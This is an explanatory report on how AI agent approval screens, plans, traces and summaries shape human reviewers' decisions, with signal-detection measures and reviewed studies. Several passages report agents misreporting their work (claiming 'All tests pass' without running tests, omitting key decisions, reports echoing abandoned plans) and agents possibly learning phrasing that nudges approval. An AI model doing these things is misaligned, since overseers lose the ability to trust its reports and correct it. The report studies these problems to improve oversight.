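# How abstraction in oversight interfaces shifts human approval of AI actions

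## What a person sees when asked to approve an AI agent's action

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages, editing files or buying things, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions leaves the acting to its user. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define an agent as a language model combined with ordinary software that lets it call and run outside tools. The user states a goal and the agent works out the steps. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, point out that the user therefore hands over discretion as well as work. They use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does. An agent can misread the goal, plan badly, or make mistakes in carrying out a sensible plan.

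Human approval is the usual guard against this. At certain points the agent stops, a screen shows a description of its next action, and a person, called the reviewer, approves or rejects it. The oversight interface is everything the reviewer sees and clicks while deciding. Reviewers seldom look at anything else, so their decisions depend almost entirely on it.

### When an agent stops to ask

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes three common ways to decide whether an AI agent's action goes ahead: the user approves each action as it comes up, a model reviews actions automatically, or the user writes rules in advance, such as a ban on a certain type of action.

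Products differ in which actions they ask a person to approve. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. For Operator, an earlier agent that worked through a web browser, OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. OpenAI's *operator system card* lists financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events among the actions that called for safeguards such as explicit confirmation. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced that the company's personal agents, called Dots, could make purchases, each with a security check. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, the user reviews the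 items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan.

At least in coding, agents are stopping less often to ask for a person's approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that most new sessions now use a mode in which a second model, a classifier, checks each action in place of the user. Approval returns to the user when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Michael and Roesner walked through five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and saw that, under the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting, a model sometimes approved an action without notifying the user. The software can therefore determine whether a reviewer sees a display at all.

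### The five common displays

A permission prompt is a request to approve one action just before it runs. It may show the exact command or a sentence describing it. It is designed to cover just the next step and usually leaves out the steps that led to it.

A plan comes earlier than a permission prompt and covers more actions. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and the software normally blocks edits until the user accepts it. The user can approve the plan and switch to auto mode, approve it but keep checking each edit, or send the agent back to planning. The first option can cover dozens of actions that nobody has yet specified, based on a description the agent wrote beforehand. By Anthropic's count, users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts.

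A trace is the record of the agent's steps that a person can read, in full or in summary. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a trace usually includes the planned steps, text about each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, references, and screenshots if the agent used a browser. Traces get long quickly. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a single trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words.

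Summaries exist largely because of that length. Magentic-UI, the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, condenses each group of steps into a short account and adds a final summary with the answer when the task ends. It also shows an editable plan and asks for approval before actions that the user could not undo. A user can therefore see four kinds of display during one task. An agent's reviewer often sees several such displays, each with its own level of compression.

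A dashboard or aggregated log turns many actions into counts, rates and status lights. It suits a supervisor who has too many runs going to follow them individually, but its usefulness depends on what it counts. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes that interfaces report the health of the sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which an agent runs, but warns that poor metrics could lead users to believe a failing sandbox is sound.

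### One request in five wordings

In a constructed example, a clinic manager asks an agent to clear a backlog of unconfirmed appointments. The agent texts a reminder to every patient who has not confirmed, waits two days, marks the 40 bookings with no reply as stale, and proposes to cancel them. One is an MRI scan for Ruth Keller, who did not reply because the text went to a phone number she gave up last year. The scanner has no other free slot for five months.

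The manager could meet this request in any of these forms:

| Display | What the manager reads |
|---|---|
| Raw command | `appointments bulk-cancel --ids 48112,48115,48127,… --reason STALE --notify false` (with all 40 numbers) |
| One-line summary | "Clean up 40 stale appointments." |
| Dashboard count | "Backlog after approval: 0 (now 40). Actions waiting: 1." |
| List of names | "R. Keller, Tue 10:40; D. Osei, Tue 11:00; …" (40 entries) |
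| Consequence statement | "This cancels 40 patients' appointments without telling them, including Ruth Keller's MRI scan, which the clinic cannot rebook for five months; her reminder went to a disconnected number." |

All five rows describe the same action, and none is false, though "stale" is debatable. The last row is a consequence statement, a sentence that describes what an action will change and for whom, given what has happened before. The other four are abstractions in a stronger sense. Abstraction means replacing an action or its effects with a shorter description that leaves out, groups or rewords details. The clinic example contains all three operations.

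Most of the effect on the manager comes from what each view leaves out. The one-line summary omits the setting `--notify false`, so the manager does not learn that 40 people won't be told about the cancellation and that some may turn up anyway. The summary, the dashboard, the command and the list of names all omit the scan, the last two because they have no field for what an appointment is for.

An aggregate total counts a blood-pressure check that the patient can rebook for next week the same as a scan that won't be available again until the summer. A manager who pictures a typical booking among the 40 will picture the blood-pressure check.

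Rewording replaces the command's "cancel" with "clean up", and the fact that somebody did not answer one text message with "stale". "Clean up" only makes the action sound milder, but "stale" is worse because it is the agent's own earlier conclusion, shown to the manager as if it were a fact about the booking.

The raw command, the most technically exact of the five displays, also replaces people's names with identifiers. Ruth Keller appears as 48112 because the database needs a unique key for each booking and names are not unique.

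The consequence statement is also an abstraction, since it reduces 39 patients to a number and singles out one. To write it, the software would need data on what each appointment is for, how long the wait for a new one is, and which texts failed to arrive, as well as a rule for choosing to mention Keller's case. If the rule is bad, the manager gets a vivid sentence about the wrong patient. Every display includes some details and omits others, so it is fair to ask which details any given display keeps.

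### Who writes the description

The agent may choose what the reviewer reads. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that agents could subtly nudge users towards approval. For example, a system rewarded in training for finishing tasks might learn whatever phrasing gets approval. In the clinic case, the manager can be misled without any such nudging. An agent that has already classified 40 bookings as stale will describe them as stale when it asks for permission to delete them, so the manager's evidence includes the agent's mistake about Keller's phone number.

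An approval screen can describe an action using records kept separately from the agent. Passi and Singh regard an agent's own narration of why it acted as a poor substitute for reliable records. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built an approval screen on that principle. A separate recorder logs the commands the agent issues, with their settings and effects, and the screen takes its facts from this log, not from the agent's account. This protects the reviewer from a slanted account, but the screen still can't show facts that the recorder never captured, such as a patient's change of phone number.

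### Detail is different from visible consequences

Approval displays differ in the kind of information they give as well as the amount. Designers often focus on the amount, as Feng and colleagues do when they discuss how finely an interface should break down an agent's steps. They say that too little detail undermines oversight and too much overwhelms the user. That is true, but the amount of detail doesn't explain how the clinic displays differ. The raw command is full of detail, but a manager couldn't tell from it that a scan would be lost. The list of names is even longer and identifies actual people, but it doesn't show what any of them stands to lose. The consequence statement does show this, and it is shorter than either.

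The amount of detail is therefore separate from the visibility of consequences. The two can increase together, as when an engineer reads `--notify false` and sees at once what it will mean for 40 patients. But a manager who has never used the command line couldn't tell that from the same text.

Hossain and colleagues compared approval screens that separately vary how much information the reviewer gets and whether the screen connects it. In their running example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows. The plainest screen has a short description of the action. Another adds the exact file and recipient. A fuller one adds the user's original instruction and a complete log of events in time order. The last screen rearranges the same facts as the full log and connects them in a sentence above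 the buttons. That sentence begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and also gives the file's destination. It gives no verdict, so the reviewer still has to notice that the user forbade this.

An experiment that compares a summary with the full raw log tests whether more detail changes reviewers' decisions, while one that compares a summary with a statement of the action's raw consequences tests whether seeing those consequences changes them. If reviewers were just as permissive with the log as with the summary, that would not show that abstraction is harmless, because the log may not have shown them the harm.

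"Raw consequences" also slightly overstates what the manager sees. Keller has not yet missed her scan when the manager decides, so the interface can only offer a written forecast of the effect, which can be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an approval screen carry a plain-language summary of the action and a coloured signal for how easily the user can undo it, green for easy and red for impossible, with the agent's reasons and prior steps in a panel that opens on request. The cancellation would be green if the signal covered only the booking software, where staff can restore a deleted entry in seconds, but it should be red for the next five months once the clinic has given the scanner slot to someone else. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, likewise call for permission systems that make an action's consequences and reversibility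 clearer. The clinic example suggests that this is hard because the software has to model what happens outside it.

### The hypothesis and the routes by which it could be true

The hypothesis is that reviewers approve more harmful actions when the display is abstract than when it shows the consequences. If so, a manager who would refuse after reading about the MRI scan would approve "Clean up 40 stale appointments." Counting approvals isn't enough to test this, because a display might make people approve or refuse everything. The hypothesis also isn't obviously right, since a cryptic command might make a cautious manager refuse, and a suspiciously casual summary might prompt a question.

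If abstraction does raise approval, it could do so in several ways, which call for different remedies. The display may leave out the one fact that would have changed the answer. Adding the scan to the screen fixes that problem, but does little for a manager who has stopped reading because the prompts look the same every day, a decline in attention that psychologists call habituation. A tidy account of the process, with reminders sent and two days allowed for replies, may persuade the reviewer that the result must be sound. A patient who appears as 48112 may feel remote, and reviewers may give less weight to harm at such a psychological distance. A label like "stale" or a green light works as a recommendation, and people tend to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. A manager who approves a clean-up that the agent devised may also feel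 that the agent did the cancelling.

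## How to tell whether a display makes reviewers more permissive

If clinic managers approve "Clean up 40 stale appointments" more often than the consequence statement about Ruth Keller's scan, the summary may be hiding the harm from them. It is also possible that describing consequences makes them refuse any request written that way, even one to clean up bookings that patients really had abandoned.

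Telling these explanations apart requires two rates. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden requests that reviewers approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of acceptable requests they approve. A display that scared reviewers into refusing every request would have a perfect unsafe approval rate of zero, but the agent would get nothing done. Hossain and colleagues report both rates for this reason. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* similarly measures both the necessary actions that went through and the unrequested ones that participants blocked.

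If the approval rates for unsafe and legitimate actions both rise, reviewers have become more willing to approve in general. If only the rate for unsafe actions rises, they have become worse at spotting harm. Real results usually combine the two effects, and separating them takes a little mathematics.

### Separating judgement from leaning

Psychologists first used signal detection theory to study perception. In the standard example, a listener hears a faint tone on some trials and says after each trial whether there was a tone. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that every trial leaves an impression of loudness, which varies even when the sound doesn't, and the listener says yes whenever it passes their own cut-off. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the theory to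 people who check AI outputs for errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection, and lists poorly designed interfaces among the things that keep people from noticing the relevant cues.

Someone reviewing an agent's actions is trying to detect harm rather than a tone. Each request seems more or less dangerous, and the reviewer refuses those that seem dangerous enough. Harmful requests seem more dangerous on average, but some seem less dangerous than harmless ones. For example, deleting a folder called "backup" can be harmless and still look more alarming than cancelling Keller's scan, which is harmful but looks routine.

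Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression that harmful requests make and the average impression that acceptable ones make. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off. Nobody can observe the impressions, but the pattern of refusals is enough to estimate both. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses and F the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer refuses. Then:

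d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer refuses harmful and acceptable requests at the same rate. The reviewer leans toward approving when c is positive and toward refusing when it is negative.

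Take two invented reviewers, Ana and Ben, who each judge 100 harmful and 100 acceptable requests:

| | Harmful approved | Acceptable approved | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 95 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.49 | +0.40 |
| Ben | 20 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.55 |

Ana and Ben have identical unsafe approval rates. Ana can tell the requests apart but leans towards approving, whereas Ben hardly can and gets his safety record by refusing most of what he sees. If Ana moved her cut-off to the neutral point, she would approve about 11 harmful requests and 89 acceptable ones without learning anything new. Ben instead needs a display that shows him what the action does. The distinction also matters for fraudulent emails, where Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, found that reducing response bias had a greater net benefit than raising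 sensitivity.

A display can make reviewers more permissive without measurably changing their overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone. Others saw an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, in some versions with an explanation or tools for exploring alternatives. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but those who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before accepting a theme, by 0.19 to 0.34 on the c scale. (Benk and Miller count an acceptance as a "hit", so their c falls where the c defined above would rise.) People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but were just as prone to the shift. Judging word sets is very different from approving an agent's purchases, but the experiment shows why you can't tell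 from an accuracy score whether a display makes people more permissive.

The two formulas have weak points. Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is free of bias only if reviewers' impressions of harmful and acceptable requests follow bell curves of the same width, and they call the equal-width assumption particularly suspect. Harmful requests could easily vary more than acceptable ones, since some are blatant and others well hidden. Researchers can check the assumption by having reviewers rate how dangerous each request seems, because the ratings show how refusals would change at several cut-offs.

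Small samples also cause problems. A reviewer who approves every acceptable request has an F of 0, and z(0) is minus infinity. A common correction adds half a refusal to the count and one request to the total. With six acceptable requests per person, a reviewer who refuses none then gets a z(F) of −1.47 and a reviewer who refuses one gets −0.79, so a single refusal changes d′ by about 0.67. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a related problem in studies of long watch-keeping tasks. If people raise almost no false alarms to begin with, their false-alarm rate can barely fall, and a growing reluctance to raise the alarm looks the same as declining sensitivity. The same problem arises with reviewers who already approve nearly all acceptable requests.

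### Why a high approval rate says little

Companies can easily count how often users click "approve", but when dangerous requests are rare, that count is a poor measure of how well users catch them. For example, two reviewers might each see 10,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, and approve 98% of the safe ones. A careful reviewer who catches 90 of the dangerous requests approves 9,712 requests in all, or 97.1%. A careless reviewer who catches five approves 9,797, or 98.0%. Their approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, even though the careful reviewer lets through 10 dangerous actions and the careless one lets through 95. Their d′ values, which measure how well they distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones, are about 3.3 and 0.4.

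Even that small gap is unreliable. If the careless reviewer refused 3% of safe requests instead of 2%, their overall approval rate would drop to 97.0%, just below the careful reviewer's. So the high approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code's permission prompts could reflect either excellent supervision or almost none.

### How permissive a reviewer should be

A tendency to approve may be sensible, so we need a standard for "too permissive." Let G be the gain from a good action, L the loss from a bad one, and p the probability that this action is bad. Approving yields (1 − p)G − pL on average, and refusing yields zero in this simple version. Approval is therefore the better choice when p is below G/(G+L).

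If an action saves ten minutes when it goes well and takes ten hours to repair when it goes badly, the threshold is 10/610, or 1.6%. If the repair takes ten minutes, the threshold is 50%. G and L must be in the same unit, which is hard to arrange in the clinic because G is some of the manager's time and L is Ruth Keller's five-month wait.

The threshold also separates two ways a display could mislead. A screen that hides the disconnected phone number makes p look smaller than it is, while one that shows 40 bookings and no patient may make L feel smaller without changing p. Both push the manager towards approval, so a count of approvals can't distinguish them.

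Combining the threshold with the share of requests that are dangerous, r, gives the best cut-off for a reviewer of known sensitivity, as long as the two bell curves are equally wide:

best c = ln[(G/L) × (1 − r)/r] ÷ d′

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and 1% of requests are dangerous. If the harm from a bad action is ten times the benefit of a good one, the best c is about +1.15, and the reviewer should approve 56% of the dangerous requests, because being stricter would block useful work worth more than the harm prevented. If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, the best c is about −1.16, and the same reviewer should approve under 2% of the dangerous requests and only 44% of the safe ones. A positive c therefore doesn't prove that the display is at fault. Evidence of a fault would be a c that changes with the wording while the stakes stay the same, or one that doesn't change when the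 stakes do.

### Scoring confidence

A reviewer who approves a harmful action may check it later if they feel unsure, but won't if they feel certain. The Brier score measures how well reviewers' stated confidence matches their results. After each decision, the reviewer gives the probability that it was correct. The researcher subtracts the outcome (1 for a correct decision, 0 for a wrong one) from that probability, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all decisions. A lower score is better.

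Someone who is 90% sure of a decision scores 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. If nine in ten of those decisions are right, the average score is 0.09. If only six in ten are right, it is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering "50%" every time.

The Brier score depends on both how well reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy and how often they are right. A reviewer who always says 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but still scores 0.24, rather than a perfect 0. When one display has a better Brier score than another, its reviewers may simply have made fewer mistakes, so the score should be reported with a direct comparison of average confidence and accuracy.

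### What happens when dangers are rare

People searching for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets became rare, people's cut-offs moved towards answering "nothing there" by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true figure may be lower.

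People seem to miss extremely rare items even more often. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about screening luggage, and found that as items became rarer, detection fell with the logarithm of their frequency.

The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancers remained rare, at about 1% of cases. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory, while their false alarm rates were 20% and 27%, a difference that could be chance. Using the formulas above, the pooled rates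 give a c of +0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, and a d′ of 1.37 and 1.79, so the radiologists' ability to tell the cases apart may have changed as well as their leaning. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the settings differed in more than how rare cancer was, but they point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where all the patients seemed real.

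If this carries over to agents, an experiment in which half the requests are harmful will make reviewers look more vigilant than they are at work. But Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. They also describe studies with the opposite result, in which people sorted items into categories without such feedback and, as one category became rare, stretched it to include milder cases. Reading a one-line request resembles this kind of sorting, while finding the bad step in a long log is more like a search. Reviewers of agents often hear nothing after an approval, and it is unclear whether they take that to mean they were right.

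### The experiment the question needs

A proper test would randomly assign reviewers to one of at least three screens for the same set of requests: a short summary, the summary with the relevant facts listed below it, or a statement of consequences built from those same facts. Comparing the summary alone with the list would measure the effect of missing information, and comparing the list with the consequence statement would measure the effect of form alone. Each harmful request would be paired with a similarly worded acceptable one, such as a clean-up of 40 bookings whose patients had all moved away, so that reviewers couldn't tell them apart by wording.

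Reviewers should actually approve or refuse actions. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield et al., 2016) found that people performed differently when they evaluated a potentially fraudulent email than when they decided how to respond to it. The decisions should also matter to the reviewers. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets compared with equal ones, though rarity still had a stronger effect than reward.

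Unsafe requests have been too common in studies of agent approval so far. Half the requests that Hossain and colleagues showed their unpaid volunteers were malicious, and in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* seven of the 18 actions went beyond the user's request. This is largely because studies need many more requests when harmful ones are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the unsafe approval rate from 30% to 20%, a study needs about 290 harmful requests per display, even if every decision is independent. That means 580 requests per display if half are harmful, or 29,000 if 1% are.

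The mammogram study suggests avoiding this problem by using a workplace's ordinary requests. A company could add a few test requests to its employees' normal queue each week and have the software block any they approve. But the tests can change reviewers' behaviour. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) mixed 50 trials with known targets into 250 ordinary ones. People then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials, apparently because targets now seemed more common. The benefit was greatest for targets that resembled the test ones. To measure its reviewers' usual vigilance, a company would have to keep test requests rare and wait months for the result, as Evans and colleagues did.

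## How summaries of an agent's steps create false confidence

A summary of an agent's steps can make a wrong result look right if the listed steps are sensible. Such summaries save the reviewer from reading a long trace, and they describe earlier steps that a permission prompt usually leaves out.

In the clinic example, the agent could truthfully say that it sent reminders and waited two days. The manager would probably have done the same, and so may conclude that the 40 bookings are safe to cancel. But a description of the method leaves out details of individual bookings, such as Ruth Keller's disconnected number.

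A sensible process is some evidence of a correct result, but that evidence is weaker the more often wrong results come with an equally sensible account. If nearly all of the agent's failures look orderly in summary, the manager learns almost nothing from a summary about whether the result is correct, and any confidence it gives is false.

The account could mislead the manager in three ways. It could be true but omit the disconnected number. It could be false, for example by saying that every text had arrived. Or it could be true and mention the failed delivery, but look so orderly otherwise that the manager stops reading. Adding the missing fact fixes an omission, and comparing the account with a separate log reveals a falsehood. Neither helps in the third case, because the account is already complete and accurate.

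### When people could read every step

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at a large technology company, each with 12 employees already familiar with AI agents. In the first, participants used the ordinary version of Magentic-UI, with its full trace, to run three web tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and working out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the participants and the agent together produced wrong results for 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

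In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log recorded three items going into the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

Most of the other errors were harder to see. When the agent couldn't find the aquarium's youth price, it usually estimated one, as it did in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them went on to get the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI flagged it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The appetiser heading was visible on the screen, but for most of the faulty recipe lists the agent had not scrolled down to that section, an omission that a record of actions doesn't naturally show.

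These counts don't show how much the trace contributed, since nobody did the tasks without one and the agent's own ability also affects them. Noticing a problem also didn't always stop participants from trusting the agent. One saw that the agent had strayed from the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes in order. A "citation" summary was a short paragraph justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family wanted no guest passes. It mostly didn't follow the order of events.

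Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. They could also say that they had too little information, an answer the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. The full trace was always available.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct answers recognised | 92% | 83% | 100% |
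| Average time on wrong answers | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |
| Times participants consulted the full trace | 4 | 2 | 8 |

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the process seemed reasonable. Six of the 12 gave this explanation at least once, including one who wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Others pointed to the mere presence of evidence, and one of them had seen all the information they would have used themselves and still got the answer wrong. These participants were describing over-persuasion, and the flowchart, the summary that most emphasised process, did worst.

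The ranking of the three designs is less certain. Each design was tested on different tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only six judgements out of 23. People spent longer with the specification and consulted the full trace more often, partly because they found the specification disjointed. It may have helped more by prompting them to check the trace than through the information it contained.

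A description of process can still be useful. One participant caught an error because the flowchart had no step for checking whether a review's author had a child, which the task required. A flowchart can show that a step is missing, but not whether the agent carried out the listed steps well.

The specification could also mislead. When the agent's trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the researchers still ticked it. This was realistic, because software that summarises a trace often has no other information.

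### Faster checking, and more confidence in mistakes

The third study tested a new interface that linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with a copy of the original. Half of the answers were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. That puts seconds and confidence ratings on the same scale. For two separate sets of observations:

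g = (new average − old average) ÷ s × [1 − 3/(4·df − 1)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the two sets combined, and df is the number of observations minus two. The term in square brackets shrinks the result slightly, because effect sizes calculated from small samples tend to be too large. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 averaged 3.64 with the original interface and 4.82 with the new one. The combined standard deviation was about 1.34, which gives an effect size of 0.88, or 0.85 after correction for the sample of 22 observations (Hedges' g). The new interface made participants faster when they caught an error (g = −0.65), but it saved less time over all tasks (g = −0.29). Accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18).

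The published percentages and averages imply these counts:

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Time taken to catch an error | 271 s | 230 s |

The new interface didn't reduce the number of missed errors. Accuracy rose only because participants accepted two correct answers they would otherwise have rejected. With the original interface, they were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, and that doubt could have prompted a second look. This difference disappeared with the new interface.

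These results come from very few people. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in confidence is 0.01 to 1.88, and the interval for faster error-finding is −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the formula treats the 22 missed errors as independent even though they came from 12 people.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks were partly to blame. One participant said that the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, and concluded that the results were correct. Many checked whatever was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have made accuracy more similar across the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't do that in everyday life.

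Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) had a similar result in *HANSEL*, which tested an interface that picks out the web pages an agent relied on, restores them as the agent saw them and highlights the evidence. Fourteen people did four tasks with this interface and four with a plainer display of the answer and its source links. Correct answers took an average of 130 seconds with the new interface and 168 with the plainer one. Accuracy was 82% with the new interface and 75% with the plainer one, a difference that could be due to chance, while confidence was 6.05 out of 7 compared with 4.82. Some of that extra confidence may have been deserved, since the ratings aren't broken down by whether the answer was right. But Zhang and colleagues observed that some participants mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, and accepted the answer without examining whether it had carried them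 out correctly.

Seeing an account of an AI's reasoning doesn't always make people accept more of its wrong answers, though. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems and asked whether each was correct. Half the answers were wrong, and few participants could solve the problems themselves. Each group had 25 people. Those who saw only the answers accepted 54% of the wrong ones and 60% of the correct ones. Those who also saw a summary of the model's reasoning accepted 51% and 66%, and those who saw the full reasoning accepted 54% and 75%. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but in these figures the full trace raised acceptance only of correct answers. An explanation written to defend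 the answer raised acceptance of wrong ones to 58%, but with about 100 such judgements per group, that increase could easily be noise.

Whether people accepted an answer depended more on how convincing they found the summary than on whether they had one. When they rated it helpful, they accepted the answer 77% of the time, compared with 25% when they didn't. Their accuracy was almost the same in both cases, at 57% and 58%. They may have called a summary helpful because they already believed the answer. An exam answer also differs greatly from an agent's action, since it has no cart or booking system that anyone could check.

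### What agents leave out of their own reports

Researchers wrote the summaries in the second Magentic-UI study, but in ordinary use the agent usually writes its own. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on real projects. They compared the agent's stated plan, its logged actions (355,942 across all sessions) and its final message to the user. They used a language model to split each final message into separate claims, then matched each claim to at most one logged action, using file names and commands where possible and a model's judgement otherwise.

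On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. This figure is low partly because the reports were short. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report had four claims, so with one action per claim, even a perfect report of that length would cover only about 7%. A second measure is less affected by report length. The researchers gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action behind it, such as reading files or running commands. Its lists scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 (no match with the log) to 1 (a perfect match).

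A report that leaves out many of the agent's actions is only a weak sign that the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where that happened, the share of actions left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

The comparison with the plan is more worrying for anyone who approves plans. Agents abandoned 28% of the steps they had announced. To find out whether their reports followed the plan or the log, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned all three into sequences of action types and calculated:

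drift = C(report, plan) − C(report, log)

C is the share of the report's sequence that also appears, in the same order, in the other record. A positive drift means the report resembles the plan more than what happened. The median drift was zero, so reports in general didn't favour the plan. But drift rose as the agent departed further from its plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. A manager who approved a plan and later reads a report that resembles it will feel reassured, and the resemblance tends to mislead when the agent has done something else. The measure is crude, because it sorts about four claims into six types of action, and it doesn't prove any particular claim is false.

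Omissions matter most when they conceal a choice the user would have wanted to make. For *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues collected 100 real coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had decided without confirmation. They cut each record off just before the objection and marked the decision, its effect, and the smallest set of evidence that revealed it. In their illustrative example, an agent tidying up after a session risks deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. Because a user objected in every session they chose, the collection can't be used to estimate how often such choices go unnoticed.

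Sun and colleagues also adapted five documented failures into research tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Working normally, the agent didn't disclose the key issue in any of them. In one task, a check of the connection to an outside service passed because the software reused a stored response instead of contacting the service. A report that "the checks passed" would be true, but a reader would take it to mean that the connection worked. When the researchers added a tool that made the agent review the evidence before reporting, it disclosed the problem in all five tasks. They ran each version only once per task, so the results show that the omission can happen and that prompting a review can fix it, but they don't reliably show how often either occurs.

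### When the report is false

Some reports contain claims that the agent's records contradict or don't support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found the claim "All tests pass" in a report on a session in which the agent had searched the text of the test files but never run a test. They tried to measure how common such claims are, but the model they used to judge them agreed poorly with a human reader and was too lenient, so they draw no conclusion from its figures.

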